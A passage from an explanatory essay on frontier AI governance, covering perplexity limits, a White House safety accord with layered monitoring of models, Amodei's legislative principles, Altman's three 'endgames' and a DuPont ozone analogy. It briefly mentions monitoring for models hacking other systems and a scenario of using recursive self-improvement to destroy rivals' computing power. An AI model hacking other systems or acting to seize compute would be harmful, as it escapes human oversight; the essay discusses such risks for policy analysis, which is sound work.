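Kaplan's other objection is harder to meet. He argued that if companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have distinguished between the two models.

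Perplexity also doesn't measure anything relative to people. Small language models already predict text better than people do, although people remain better at many other things. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but whoever sets that limit will need a different measure.

### The White House accord has no speed limit

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, two months before this dispute. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for his AI company and Huang for Nvidia. The signatories include all the American frontier developers discussed here and one of their chip suppliers, Nvidia.

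Mascellino describes the four layers of control that the companies endorsed. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and watch for any risk that a model hacks other systems. An internal team should check that those controls work, and so should an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

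Nothing in these layers limits how fast a company may train or improve its models. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but they did not agree on a capability level at which anyone must stop or wait. The six companies already followed several of the practices, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump described it as "morally binding", and its text mentions only that laws or regulations might make sense eventually. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was just "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

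The accord could still help someone negotiate a joint commitment. Meta and SpaceXAI have signed on to outside checks, and the companies will meet regularly with the government watching. If they later agreed on a waiting period, their auditors could check that too. Once one signatory's lawyers or Congress had dealt with the antitrust risk, the next step would be for that signatory to propose a common waiting period and ask the others to answer in public.

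### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan goes further than the accord. Its first step is embedded evaluators, its second is common safety standards and limits on pace in democratic countries, and its third is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify the other's compliance. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in that order. Even the full plan would not satisfy those who want a pause.

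In November he outlined five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Every frontier developer would have to host embedded evaluators. A waiting period would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The last principle, pacing the frontier, would limit how fast capabilities advance relative to safety.

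Such a law would serve the same purpose as the assurance contract without anyone having to collect signatures. Congress could set the starting date, decide which companies the law covers, give inspectors legal powers and fine companies that cheat. It could also require the 60 days that Anthropic has so far been unwilling to adopt alone. If race pressure is the only reason Anthropic chose 14 days, it should be ready to accept 60 as soon as its American rivals face the same rule.

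Republicans have done little to regulate AI development, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Their leaders have backed calls for legislation, though the White House may be unreceptive, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a bill would need many Republican votes or Trump's consent. Public support from all five companies might help secure either. Amodei's essay gives Anthropic's position, and activists can ask the other four companies which of the five principles they would accept.

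### Three endgames and two treaties

Altman prefers an international body. In mid-October he told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing superintelligence safely, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported. Public knowledge of his remarks comes from unnamed people who heard about them.

He favoured an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, to enforce safety standards for AI. Altman and Brockman had suggested a similar body in 2023 that could inspect systems, require audits and track the use of computing power and energy. Every country with a frontier developer would have to take part. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't force a country to comply, so an AI agency would need stronger powers or very willing members.

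Another option, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Hassabis, is modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN. It would merge the main AI companies or pool what they produce, and supply new models to participating countries. Making the companies one organisation would end the race between them, but it would also give whoever ran it a great deal of power.

Altman named the remaining option after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Under it, the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would use its wealth to deprive every rival of computing power, or "melt everyone else's GPUs" (their AI chips). Altman said this was obviously bad and that he had included it for completeness. Some employees reportedly took the option as a dig at Anthropic.

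Altman said that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which option to push for. He also said that the first two needed large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime. Yet OpenAI had already paused its most capable models for eleven days, until about two weeks earlier. He may have meant only that it could not give up its position permanently, which would still allow more short pauses.

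The international plans discussed outside the companies would require much more than inspections. Lifland gives Plan A and Plan S as examples of a slowdown deal that the United States should try to negotiate with China. Plan A is one of the AI 2040 scenarios, which also include a Plan B in case the talks fail.

Plan S would stop progress towards superintelligence until people could develop it safely, while letting them keep using existing AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. It would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify, since better algorithms could otherwise make a small training run as dangerous as a large one. Its supporters consider the present race more dangerous than the plan, though they concede that it would sacrifice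 useful AI and America's technological lead, hurt investors, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some new opportunities for authoritarian rule.

A company cannot carry out either plan, but it can make one easier to adopt. The inspectors would need reliable ways to measure a training run and confirm what a chip is doing. Developers could start building and testing those methods in their own data centres now, without slowing down.

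### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont once faced a similar choice as the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists had warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful radiation from the sun. In 1975, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it spent most of the next decade disputing the evidence and opposing regulation.

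The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while many European countries did not. Further American rules would have hurt DuPont without restricting its European rivals. In 1986 DuPont and an American industry group came out in support of international limits, which would bind everyone. Limits would also create a market for the CFC substitutes DuPont expected to sell. Historians still argue about how much profit, science and the fear of stricter American rules each mattered.

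Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It would take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, which made it an assurance contract between governments. It also penalised countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. China joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to help developing ones pay for the change.

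DuPont then went beyond the treaty. On March 4, 1988, its chairman rejected a request from three US senators to honour the 1975 promise and stop production. Eleven days later, an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over much of the northern hemisphere. By March 24 DuPont had announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, without waiting for its competitors. DuPont changed its position within three weeks because of new evidence, but a treaty already limited its rivals and it was already working on substitutes.

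The comparison supports the companies' claim that they would accept limits more readily if their rivals had to accept them too. It also shows how long a company can go without acting on a conditional promise when it judges the evidence itself.

But DuPont had much less to lose. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its sales, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier models for nearly all of theirs. Refrigerator makers could switch to a substitute gas, but customers who want the most capable model have no safer product that does the same job. An AI company's models may also help it build better ones, whereas making more CFCs didn't make a rival better at producing them. Governments could measure CFC production in tonnes, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still arguing in December 2026 about what to measure.
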